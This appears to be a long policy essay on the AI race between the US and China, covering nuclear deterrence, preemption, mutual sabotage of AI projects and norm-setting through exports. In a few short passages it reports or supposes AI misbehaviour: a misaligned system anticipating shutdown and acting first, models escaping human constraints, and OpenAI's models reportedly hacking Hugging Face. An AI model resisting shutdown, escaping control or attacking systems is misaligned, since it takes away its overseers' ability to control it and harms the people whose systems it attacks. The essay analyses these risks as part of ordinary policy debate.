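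A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why certainty matters so much. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the strike itself. Striking pays only if

πV − (1 − π)D > I.

If retaliation would destroy 30 cities, an attack with a 90% chance of success still has an expected loss of three cities. To get the expected loss below one city, the attacker needs a chance of success above 96.7% and good reason to trust that estimate. The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, in which it assumes that the winner dominates in every domain and no second strike is possible. Fearon disputes this assumption, so the paper's result is no evidence against him.

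An attacker might settle for less than complete success, however. Winter-Levy says nuclear strategists have long disagreed about how much partial success is worth. Most academics think destroying 90% of an arsenal is nearly worthless, because the remaining 10% would be devastating. US policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more credible. On this second view, AI could shift the balance between nuclear powers well before it made a splendid first strike possible.

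*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case against Fearon. It argues that cost, rather than physics, has prevented a disarming strike. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. By the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the engineering and paperwork might cut the leading country's costs by a factor of ten while its rival's stay the same. The leader could then afford radar and laser satellites to search the oceans, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. If the rival built more silos, each would cost more than the leader would spend to defeat it.

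The tenfold fall in cost that Pimpale forecasts is too small to tip the balance in the example, which requires a hundredfold fall, to $100,000 per interceptor. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile, before the other side adds any decoys. Even a tenfold fall is hard to derive from the evidence. At the two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, research and overheads account for roughly half to two thirds of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale's partial answer is that the price of components also includes a lot of engineering. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand.

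Pimpale is right that the size of the gap matters. In Winter-Levy's account, a window of vulnerability opens if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened country adapts. Some adaptations, such as netting and decoys, might take weeks, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first American Columbia-class submarine, begun in 2020, is due in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. The threatened country also might not notice the window. Thousands of new satellites would be hard to miss, but it could fail to see a sudden improvement in how a rival analyses pictures already collected.

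So deterrence limits how far a nuclear state can safely fall behind in AI. Its rival's lead must stay shorter than the time the state needs to protect its own forces. The state can meet that condition by developing AI faster or by hardening its forces earlier, and hardening them earlier does not reduce AI safety.

### When belief is enough

A state may act as if it were vulnerable even when it is not. The RAND analyst Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. Mueller and Fearon can both be right, because a disarming strike might be unrealistic and a government that feared one might still do something desperate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick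 to attack in a crisis.

An attacker seems less likely to be falsely confident than a defender is to be falsely afraid. To act on false confidence, a president would have to trust an untested system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, whereas a frightened government only has to put its forces on higher alert or build more of them, which states do routinely. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all upgrading their arsenals to close perceived gaps in deterrence.

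Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, is an example of deterrence from outside AI. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate, despite growing American missile defences. Russia has still developed ways around those defences. The missile could be stabilising if it reassures Moscow that its deterrent will survive. But if Russia launched it early in a crisis to keep it safe, Washington might mistake the launch for the start of an attack.

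Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to oversell the military potential of AGI to an insecure rival. He doubts that the US government could do much about this even if it tried, because companies have strong incentives to oversell AGI to investors and get more attention than the government does. Trump's talk of winning AI does not help, since anyone in Beijing who believes it has to conclude that second place means defeat.

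### The case that speed is safer

Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, argues, contrary to the usual worry about haste, that moving quickly to AGI would shorten the most dangerous period. In her view, that period is the long, murky one before AGI arrives, when governments know that something transformative is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. That uncertainty leads to miscalculation. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A slow transition could also leave the world with a patchwork of secret "almost-AGIs" that fail in unpredictable ways. Once it arrived, AGI itself might calm crises by helping leaders foresee how others would react.

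Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, and the argument is most persuasive on that assumption. Miles Brundage, in the next essay, expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is roughly right, the murky period will be short whatever governments do, and hurrying can shorten it only slightly.

Halving the length of the period reduces the total risk only if the risk in each month less than doubles. The monthly risk would plausibly rise, since faster progress leaves less time to protect submarines, test warning systems or work out what a rival's new model can do. No existing measurement settles whether that rise would outweigh the benefit of a shorter period.

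The more serious difficulty is transparency. Kreps assumes a moderate amount of it, so that governments and companies can see each other's test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. Without that, rivals' progress is as hard to see in a fast transition as in a slow one, and everyone has less time to think. AI is hard to observe even when nobody is hiding it, because data and code can't be counted from a satellite as missiles can. Brundage thinks outsiders can estimate a country's computing power, but that it is much harder to verify what the country uses it for.

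Racing gives developers a reason to hide more. A country that publishes its progress helps its rival copy it and judge how hard to push. Kreps concedes that this is a real prisoner's dilemma, in which the open side may be at a disadvantage, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She hopes that small, verifiable steps could get around the problem. Perhaps they could, but two governments willing to take them would already be cooperating on what makes a race dangerous. She concludes that countries should treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than as the secret weapon that current talk of a race makes it out to be. Her essay therefore argues for fast, open development, and it lends little support to racing in the sense of accepting less caution to get ahead.

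Some early evidence also counts against the hope that AI would calm a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had frontier models play the leaders of nuclear powers in simulated confrontations. In the 268 cases where the study could observe what followed a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and crossing a nuclear threshold usually led to counter-escalation. These were language models playing a game with nothing real at stake, and Kreps has in mind a system that advises leaders rather than replacing them. Still, a general who asked such a model how an enemy would respond to a threat might get an answer shaped by the same tendencies.

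### The security dilemma and the pressure to automate

Arming for defence can frighten a neighbour into arming too, which leaves both less secure. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, whose account Kreps draws on, explained it mainly by uncertainty, because a state that cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones will assume the worst. AI makes the two very hard to tell apart, because the same model can plan supply routes or pick targets. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race itself creates the dilemma, since each country takes the other's investment as evidence of a race.

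One result is that governments have less time to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Horowitz explains that if AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing before it can make a considered choice. It then has reason to adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, or pre-delegation, which gives lower-ranking commanders authority to fire. Measures that protect a deterrent can also add risks. Winter-Levy observes that mobile launchers are harder to hit when they drive faster, but also more likely to crash. Units that keep radio silence to avoid detection are harder to call back.

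Militaries may also be tempted to automate their warning systems. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an incoming American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a military with an AI warning system might remove the person in Petrov's position, or that the person might trust the system too much to overrule it. Developers would have to train such a system mostly on simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones. On the other hand, a reliable system that detected a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, and militaries generally dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons.

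Horowitz thinks the outcome depends mainly on how much a state trusts its second strike. The more secure it feels, the less reason it has to automate in dangerous ways. By 2024, France, China, Britain and the United States had said that they would keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Horowitz's list of these states does not include Russia, North Korea or Pakistan, and he thinks the last two might be more tempted. Rendall and colleagues raise the same concern about weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system, also known as Perimeter. Accounts differ, but most suggest that it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond.

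This is a problem for deterrence through a large lead. The further ahead one country gets, the less its rivals trust their own deterrents, and the more reason they have to hand decisions to machines that might start a war by mistake. An American lead that drove Russia to automate would make Americans less safe, no matter how well American systems worked. Rough parity, with secure forces on both sides, avoids giving either side that reason to automate.

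### What threats can do about the other four risks

Deterrence offers some protection against misuse when there is someone to threaten. A state that helps a terrorist group build a weapon could lose its cities and government in retaliation. But a threat deters individuals and small groups only if they expect to be identified and care about being punished. Fearon remarks that if AGI let anyone design a deadly pathogen, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. He is less worried about governments, which have so far mostly refrained from using biological weapons, perhaps in part because they fear retaliation and infecting their own people. He expects AI to harm security more by spreading such weapons to individuals and small groups than by upsetting the balance between great powers.

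Deterrence does not prevent a state's own accidents. A threat from Beijing cannot stop an American warning system from mistaking a flock of birds for a missile, and short decision times make the mistake harder to catch. Rivals that deter each other can still make agreements that might help. Horowitz suggests one on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, so that neither side takes the other's malfunction for an attack.

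Threats could deter another country from developing AI recklessly. Brundage would allow a coalition of states, in extreme cases, to threaten action against a country that broke agreed safety standards and whose AI poses a clear and imminent danger as a result. Such deterrence would address accidents and misalignment, but it requires standards and a way to check compliance, and a national lead in AI provides neither.

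The misaligned system itself is a poor target for deterrence because it has no territory and may be indifferent to missiles aimed at its developer's country. The obvious threat is to shut it down, but Rendall and colleagues think this could create a security dilemma between people and AI. Humans would fear that the system was about to gain the advantage, the system would anticipate a shutdown, and each might have a reason to act first.

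In an emergent interaction, there may be nobody to threaten, because neither government chooses the result if two military systems respond to each other faster than their operators can follow. A threat of retaliation may only add another automatic response to the exchange.

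## Preemption: getting advanced AI before a rival does

Deterrence works if a country can be somewhat behind its rival and still make an attack not worth launching. People who make the preemption argument doubt that this will last. If the first country to build advanced AI could disarm all the others, a country could protect itself only by building it first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays contain the most sweeping version of this argument. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he compares the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons and predicts that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The argument rests on the four assumptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum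 identified: AGI is near, sole control of it brings a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who wins (because a hostile winner would dominate everyone else), and a rival is racing or soon will be. It follows that a nation should get AGI first, provided that going faster makes this more likely and that the nation could control what it built.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes a milder case. The company argues that AI will soon let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and could shift the balance of power, so democracies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. But Anthropic thinks the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest and wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Two of its three proposals would lengthen the lead by slowing China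 down, through tighter controls on chips and on access to American models. In September its head, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that building the technology too fast is reckless. According to *The Race to What?* (2026), a critical essay by the education writer Stefan Bauschard, Amodei would still have democracies slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. Someone can therefore accept much of the preemption argument and still want to go slower.

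### Could a small lead become decisive?

Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028. If it is right, the argument for preemption is urgent, but AGI would not automatically let one country conquer another. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which other countries could do too. They think a decisive military advantage would require superintelligence, a jump in military capability too fast for other states to match, and new weapons that could defeat nuclear retaliation.

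The Commission recommended a race to AGI, but the military argument is about superintelligence. An intelligence explosion would lead from one to the other, through a feedback loop in which AI takes over AI research and builds better AI, which then does the research faster. Oscar Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a small lead could grow rapidly once one group had automated its research.

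Suppose a country is six months ahead when AI takes over its research, and the research then runs ten times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made the equivalent of five years' progress at the old pace. A two-year lead would give it 20 years' progress, and a two-week lead about five months'.

If AI progress is running at ten times its old pace, a rival that steals each new model within a month is never more than ten months of old-pace progress behind, however long it would have needed to build the model itself. Delaney therefore thinks that a large gap may never open if the laggard can still steal models deep into an intelligence explosion.

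Anthropic's account of the competition suggests that copying is common. Anthropic says that American models are at least several months ahead and that Chinese companies have stayed that close partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chinese companies have also obtained American chips illegally. In one case, prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, gives more credit to Chinese engineering. Zhou reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent evaluation. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, beat its American competitors on one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities.

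If Anthropic is right about the cause, moving faster is a poor way for American companies to lengthen their lead, because each advance also gives Chinese companies something better to copy. Better security and tighter export controls would slow the copying without making American developers any less careful.

A stolen model still needs chips to run on. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. If AI systems do the research, the number of chips limits how many can work at once, so a country with a tenth of the chips might have the same model but a tenth as many AI researchers. This is probably the best reason to think that a small lead could grow despite espionage. The chip gap would matter less if electricity became the main constraint, as Zhou says the industry now generally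 believes. Anthropic lists abundant cheap energy among China's strengths.

The leader would then have to turn its research into military power. Anthropic thinks a government could put a new capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating drone swarms, into the field in "weeks, not years". That is plausible for software, but the country also has to build the drones, which Bauschard says takes minerals, components, energy, factories, trained engineers and supply chains. Bauschard also asks what a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. A lead in cyberattack that the other side cannot detect or recover from would be serious, but a higher place on a general leaderboard might mean very little.

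Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle, for the reasons James Fearon gives about the second strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could subdue adversaries in many ways, such as suddenly destroying their critical infrastructure, but could not prevent nuclear retaliation. A state with a strategic monopoly could prevent that too, leaving its rivals at its mercy. Only a strategic monopoly fits Aschenbrenner's phrase "complete dominance". Subnuclear dominance looks much easier to reach and would still be frightening for a country like Taiwan, but it would justify taking fewer risks to get there first than a strategic monopoly would.

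### What a hostile winner would do

Anthropic's evidence about the Chinese government mostly concerns repression at home. In Xinjiang, security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Anthropic adds that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to watch and punish others, and that AI may end this dependence. This is a strong reason to fear what AI could do to people who already live under such a government, but weaker evidence that the same government would try to rule anyone else.

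Even a state with a decisive advantage might hold back. Delaney notes that a state can be sure of beating any adversary and still suffer heavy losses. It might lose a few cities to surviving missiles, or lose the gains from trade. But no government can rely on such restraint, because nobody could punish the winner for breaking promises it made beforehand.

China has the same reason to distrust the United States. Katzke and Futerman quote an earlier essay in which Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Readers in Beijing could reasonably take this as a plan for permanent American dominance. So the premise that a hostile winner would dominate everyone is plausible enough to make each government worry about the other.

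### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China is competing in AI. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, according to Anthropic, and its armed forces use commercial Chinese models. But the preemption argument depends on the more specific claim that China is trying, or will soon try, to be the first to get AI powerful enough to dominate others.

Much of the evidence suggests that China's AI priorities differ from America's. On the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a specialist on Chinese AI calls China's approach "quite different" from the American focus on AGI and superintelligence. Anthropic describes China's national AI+ programme, which aims to spread AI through the country's economy and government. In the November 2026 forum post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs reports the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously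 but not superintelligence.

Chinese officials have also planned for a loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this planning to a safety framework from September 2024. In it, regulators would not rule out that future AI might replicate itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A revised framework a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Earlier that year, China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

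In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

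The essay does not promise a slowdown. Its remedies, which the journal's website repeated in *Building a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System Together* (2026), include firm red lines for safety but also room for industry to experiment. Cooperation would begin with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. Some readers think the essay reflects the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. In any case, people can fear losing control of AI and still race to build it. American developers have warned of this danger for years while building ever more capable models.

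Chinese companies talk openly about AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If an intelligence explosion is possible, these statements matter more than official doctrine, because a company could start one even if no government had decided to seek dominance. But a company can want to automate research without seeking dominance. The evidence fits companies trying to catch up and cut costs at least as well as it fits a national project to reach superintelligence first.

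The premise also covers the future, and American behaviour may help make it come true. On 13 September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and called for comprehensive improvements to AI security, according to The Straits Times. Governments respond this way when they start to see a rival's lead as a threat. On the other hand, Trump said in November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Neither side has given much detail, but if each government were certain that the other was seeking dominance, they would have had little to agree on.

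### The Manhattan Project as a precedent

The Commission modelled its programme on the Manhattan Project, which the United States began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Hendrycks and colleagues put the project's cost at 0.4% of US GDP. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around that time because its original purpose had gone, but nearly everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

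The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but it continued after that fear had ended. Its leaders had new reasons to go on, since the war with Japan was not over and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. By then the project also had factories, budgets and staff whose careers depended on it, and the weapon was nearly ready. A crash programme to beat China to superintelligence could easily continue in the same way if it turned out that China was not building one. To avoid this, a government would have to decide beforehand what evidence would make it stop, and who would check for it.

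The US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is also evidence of how much a country gains by being first. In that time, the United States could not force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe or prevent the blockade of Berlin. The monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modelled on an American design that spies in the Manhattan Project had passed on.

Advocates of preemption can fairly answer that early atomic bombs were few and hard to deliver, and that a superintelligence might be able to do far more, including finding and stopping rival projects. But the winner would also have to be willing to stop them. The United States did not attack Soviet nuclear facilities during its monopoly, even though an attack would never again be so safe. A temporary lead becomes lasting dominance only if the leader sabotages, coerces or attacks those who try to catch up, and people who want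 their country to win the race should be ready to say whether they would support that.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman grant the premises that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They conclude that, under these premises, a race would increase the risk of war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power that could end liberal democracy in the winning country.

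The argument about war is the simplest. If American superintelligence would make Chinese and Russian nuclear weapons useless, both countries have to regard the project as a threat to their existence and act before it succeeds, because afterwards they will be unable to. A state in this position might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. Bauschard makes the same point about the overwhelming lead that some Americans want, which Beijing could see as a sign that it is running out of time to act.

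Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without this danger: the rival does not understand what superintelligence would mean, the racer keeps its project secret, or the rival believes it could win. They think secrecy is probably impossible on the necessary scale. The other two conditions weaken the case for racing. If China's government does not understand what is at stake, it is hardly racing to build superintelligence, and if it thinks it can win, China is probably close enough that an American victory is uncertain.

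The preemption argument better fits one case, in which Chinese companies might approach superintelligence for commercial reasons while their government paid little attention. The United States would then have a competitor to worry about and less reason to fear an attack. But Beijing could order these companies to stop, so convincing the Chinese government of the danger would be an alternative to outrunning them.

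If the prize is smaller than Aschenbrenner claims, rivals might not risk a nuclear war over it. For example, a country might want dominance below the nuclear level even though its rivals would not attack to prevent it. The race would then be less likely to cause a war, but losing it would also be less terrible, so a country should accept less danger in order to win.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They observe that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of its own country if nobody controlled it. AI would bring a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely quickly, and that is when control should be hardest.

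Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will improve explosively. If it does, a hurried developer has a 40% chance of losing control, and if it does not, the chance is 5%. The overall risk is then 15.5%, and an official might think that worth taking to avoid Chinese domination. But coming first is decisive only if AI improves explosively, and in that case the risk is 40%. In the other 70% of cases the risk is low, but so is the value of winning. The official should therefore weigh the value of winning against the 40% risk rather than the 15.5% average.

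### Sabotage as a deterrent

The threat of a preventive attack might discourage anybody from racing. Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear states that can all retaliate. Wang is an unexpected co-author because in January 2025, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, he had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

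According to the theory, a state that rushes towards superintelligence endangers its rivals because it may dominate them if it succeeds, and the AI may harm everyone if the state loses control of it. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, by covertly spoiling the training of a model or physically damaging the data centres. A state that expects this will not try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what goes on inside them.

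Delaney breaks the theory into three claims and puts a probability on each, assuming that the United States leads and China responds:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

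Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its proponents predict, and about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney presents the figures as personal judgements, and the results are sensitive to them. Raising every estimate by ten percentage points would bring the chance of success to 39%, while lowering every one by ten would bring it to 15%. But anyone who relies on MAIM to prevent a race has to accept some risk of the war it is meant to avoid.

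Critics doubt that there are clear red lines, because progress towards superintelligence is gradual, unlike a nuclear launch. The United States could keep adding computing power in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Delaney collects answers to such objections, partly from a response by Hendrycks and a colleague, Khoja. One answer is that vague lines can also deter. Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably intrude more often if it knew that none would. Another answer is that a state can show where its limits are by escalating gradually, starting with cyberattacks and minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate.

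These answers are reasonable, but an intelligence explosion would be harder to detect than the aircraft a NATO country can see. Its signs would appear mainly inside a company's data centres, and an outsider might notice them too late or believe it had seen them before they existed. A government may miss its chance to act if it waits for certainty, but acting on suspicion may start a conflict over an ordinary model. This is why the transparency that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend matters so much.

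The other doubt is whether sabotage would work. A determined government could move its training underground or spread it over many sites, and an unexpected breakthrough might leave rivals no time to respond. The reply is that the necessary chips are currently concentrated in a few places that are fairly easy to attack. Hiding or protecting them would take time and money, and the rival might catch up in the meantime. An attacker could also insert malicious code into a model, or merely claim to have done so, and the owner might then hesitate to trust the model with weapons. As a last resort, a rival could set off a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which could damage enough electronics to set AI back by years, but this would risk the war the rival hoped to avoid.

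One policy Delaney derives from MAIM is that a country should not give its AI projects the strongest cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see in and sabotage them without missiles. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the strategy, since Hendrycks and colleagues also want strong information security to stop terrorists and other rogue actors from stealing advanced models. Criminals may be able to exploit a weakness left open for Chinese intelligence, so a measure against aggression could increase the risk of misuse.

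MAIM has one advantage over a race. It gives governments some reason to slow down and keep AI under control, because its threat of sabotage covers reckless projects as well as hostile ones. An American lead gives no other government such a reason. But MAIM protects only against projects that other states can see and understand, and the time it gains is useful only if someone uses it to make AI safe.

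### What a winner could prevent

If all the premises hold and the winner keeps control of its AI, winning protects a country against domination by a rival. Until a country wins, however, racing increases the danger of a preventive attack, and a country that never wins faces that danger without gaining the protection.

Winning the race would not by itself stop a terrorist from using AI to design a pathogen. They might use an older model, or an open-weight model from a country that came second. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and another leading Chinese model are all open-weight, as Zhou notes, so anybody with enough hardware can run them. To prevent misuse, the winner would have to track advanced chips worldwide, monitor what people do with them, and shut down dangerous projects in other countries, by force if necessary. Other governments would find it hard to distinguish this from the domination that the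 race was supposed to prevent.

Less drastic measures can provide some of the same protection. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all states have an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, as they do with nuclear material. They propose keeping track of AI chips, protecting models from theft and screening users' requests. None of these measures requires one country to have a monopoly, and most would work better if rivals cooperated.

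The people who control the winning system could also misuse it. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI powerful enough to dominate other countries would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. A race makes this worse because the work has to be quick and secret, which leaves the public little say. Anthropic's observation about authoritarian rulers applies here too. Soldiers, police officers and civil servants can refuse unlawful orders, which protects democracies from leaders who want to stay in power illegally. A government that no longer needed their cooperation would be free of one of the main limits on its power.

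So it matters who exactly would win. The winner could be a president, a defence department or the head of a company, and Americans have not settled which it should be. Zhou points out that the Pentagon has treated Anthropic, one of the country's leading developers, as a supply chain risk, and sees this as a sign of deep conflict within the US government over the control of AI.

One possible safeguard is to build limits into the AI. Delaney considers having the United States train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. A similar rule could forbid the models to help anyone seize power at home. But a government in a hurry might be reluctant to restrict its own AI. Foreigners and citizens would also need a way to verify that the models had these rules, which secrecy would make very difficult.

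## Shaping norms: leading in order to set the rules

People who doubt that any country could dominate the world with AI may still want their own country to lead, because the leader may influence how everyone else builds and uses the technology. Anthropic expects the political systems that produce the most advanced AI to shape its rules and norms. These include laws, treaties, and voluntary practices such as publishing safety test results, and they will help determine whether AI is safe and whose interests it serves.

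This argument could cover more risks than deterrence or preemption. A developer whose models refuse to help anyone make nerve gas reduces the risk of misuse, and one that tests its models for deception reduces the risk of misalignment. If a leader could get the whole world to do the same, its lead would lower risks that military strength can't reduce. But the leader needs a way to spread its rules. It might sell its AI abroad with the rules built in, bargain with its rivals for common rules, or behave well and hope that others copy it.

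### Exporting AI with its rules built in

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests and cut off customers who break its terms of use. A hospital in Kenya that buys access to the model accepts those rules, whatever Kenyan law says about AI. Exports will spread good norms worldwide only if most buyers prefer the leader's product, buyers can't remove the rules, and the rules are good.

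In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, American AI is "the backbone of the global economy" and American models are one to two years ahead of China's, which gives democracies time to set the rules. The lead also attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and the coalition behind its norms. In the worse scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough, and Beijing gains influence over those markets.

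The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also includes "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning chips and data centres as well as models. Anthropic supports this policy and would profit from it. But exporting chips and data centres would not necessarily spread American rules, because the rules are in the models and American chips can run Chinese models just as well.

Built-in rules mainly reduce misuse, and they are least effective against the people most determined to misuse AI. Someone planning a cyberattack needs only one capable model that will help, so it hardly matters that 90% of the world's companies use a model that won't. The rules hinder the attacker only if the permissive model is less capable, so the protection lasts about as long as the lead. Repression raises a similar problem. Anthropic hopes that American models will make it harder for authoritarian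 states to violate people's rights, but in its better scenario, Chinese companies' main remaining customers are autocracies.

Exports could also spread good engineering. If the leader tests its models well, its customers everywhere should have fewer accidents. But any dangerous flaw the tests miss would reach all those customers too. A misaligned model that ran banks and hospitals worldwide could do more damage than one that ran them in a single country.

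Some buyers may see the rules as a reason to go elsewhere. Clement Delangue heads Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models hacked in the summer of 2026. In September he told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that Pakistan warned the Council against letting safety measures turn into "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracies. China was behind the United States at the time, so a country evidently doesn't need the best models to organise others around its view of AI.

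### Bargaining from strength

Anthropic supports safety talks with China and thinks they go best when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities. For such talks to reduce a risk, the United States has to want a safety rule enough to use its leverage on that rather than on trade. The American lead has to be what gets China to accept the rule, and each side needs some way to check that the other complies.

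In theory, a large lead could help or hurt efforts to agree on common rules. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and a country two years ahead risks less by spending a few months negotiating. But a country far behind may fear that common rules will keep it there. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told China's state-run Global Times that governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). A leading country that feels secure may also see less reason to accept rules that bind it.

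The evidence from nuclear diplomacy is also mixed. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first agreements limiting strategic weapons in 1972, when they were near parity. But in 1963, when the United States was still well ahead, both countries and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

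When the US and China held talks in 2026, the American lead was, by Anthropic's estimate, at least several months, well short of the one to two years Anthropic wants. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Within about a week, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a communication channel for such incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify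 or what each side would tell the other.

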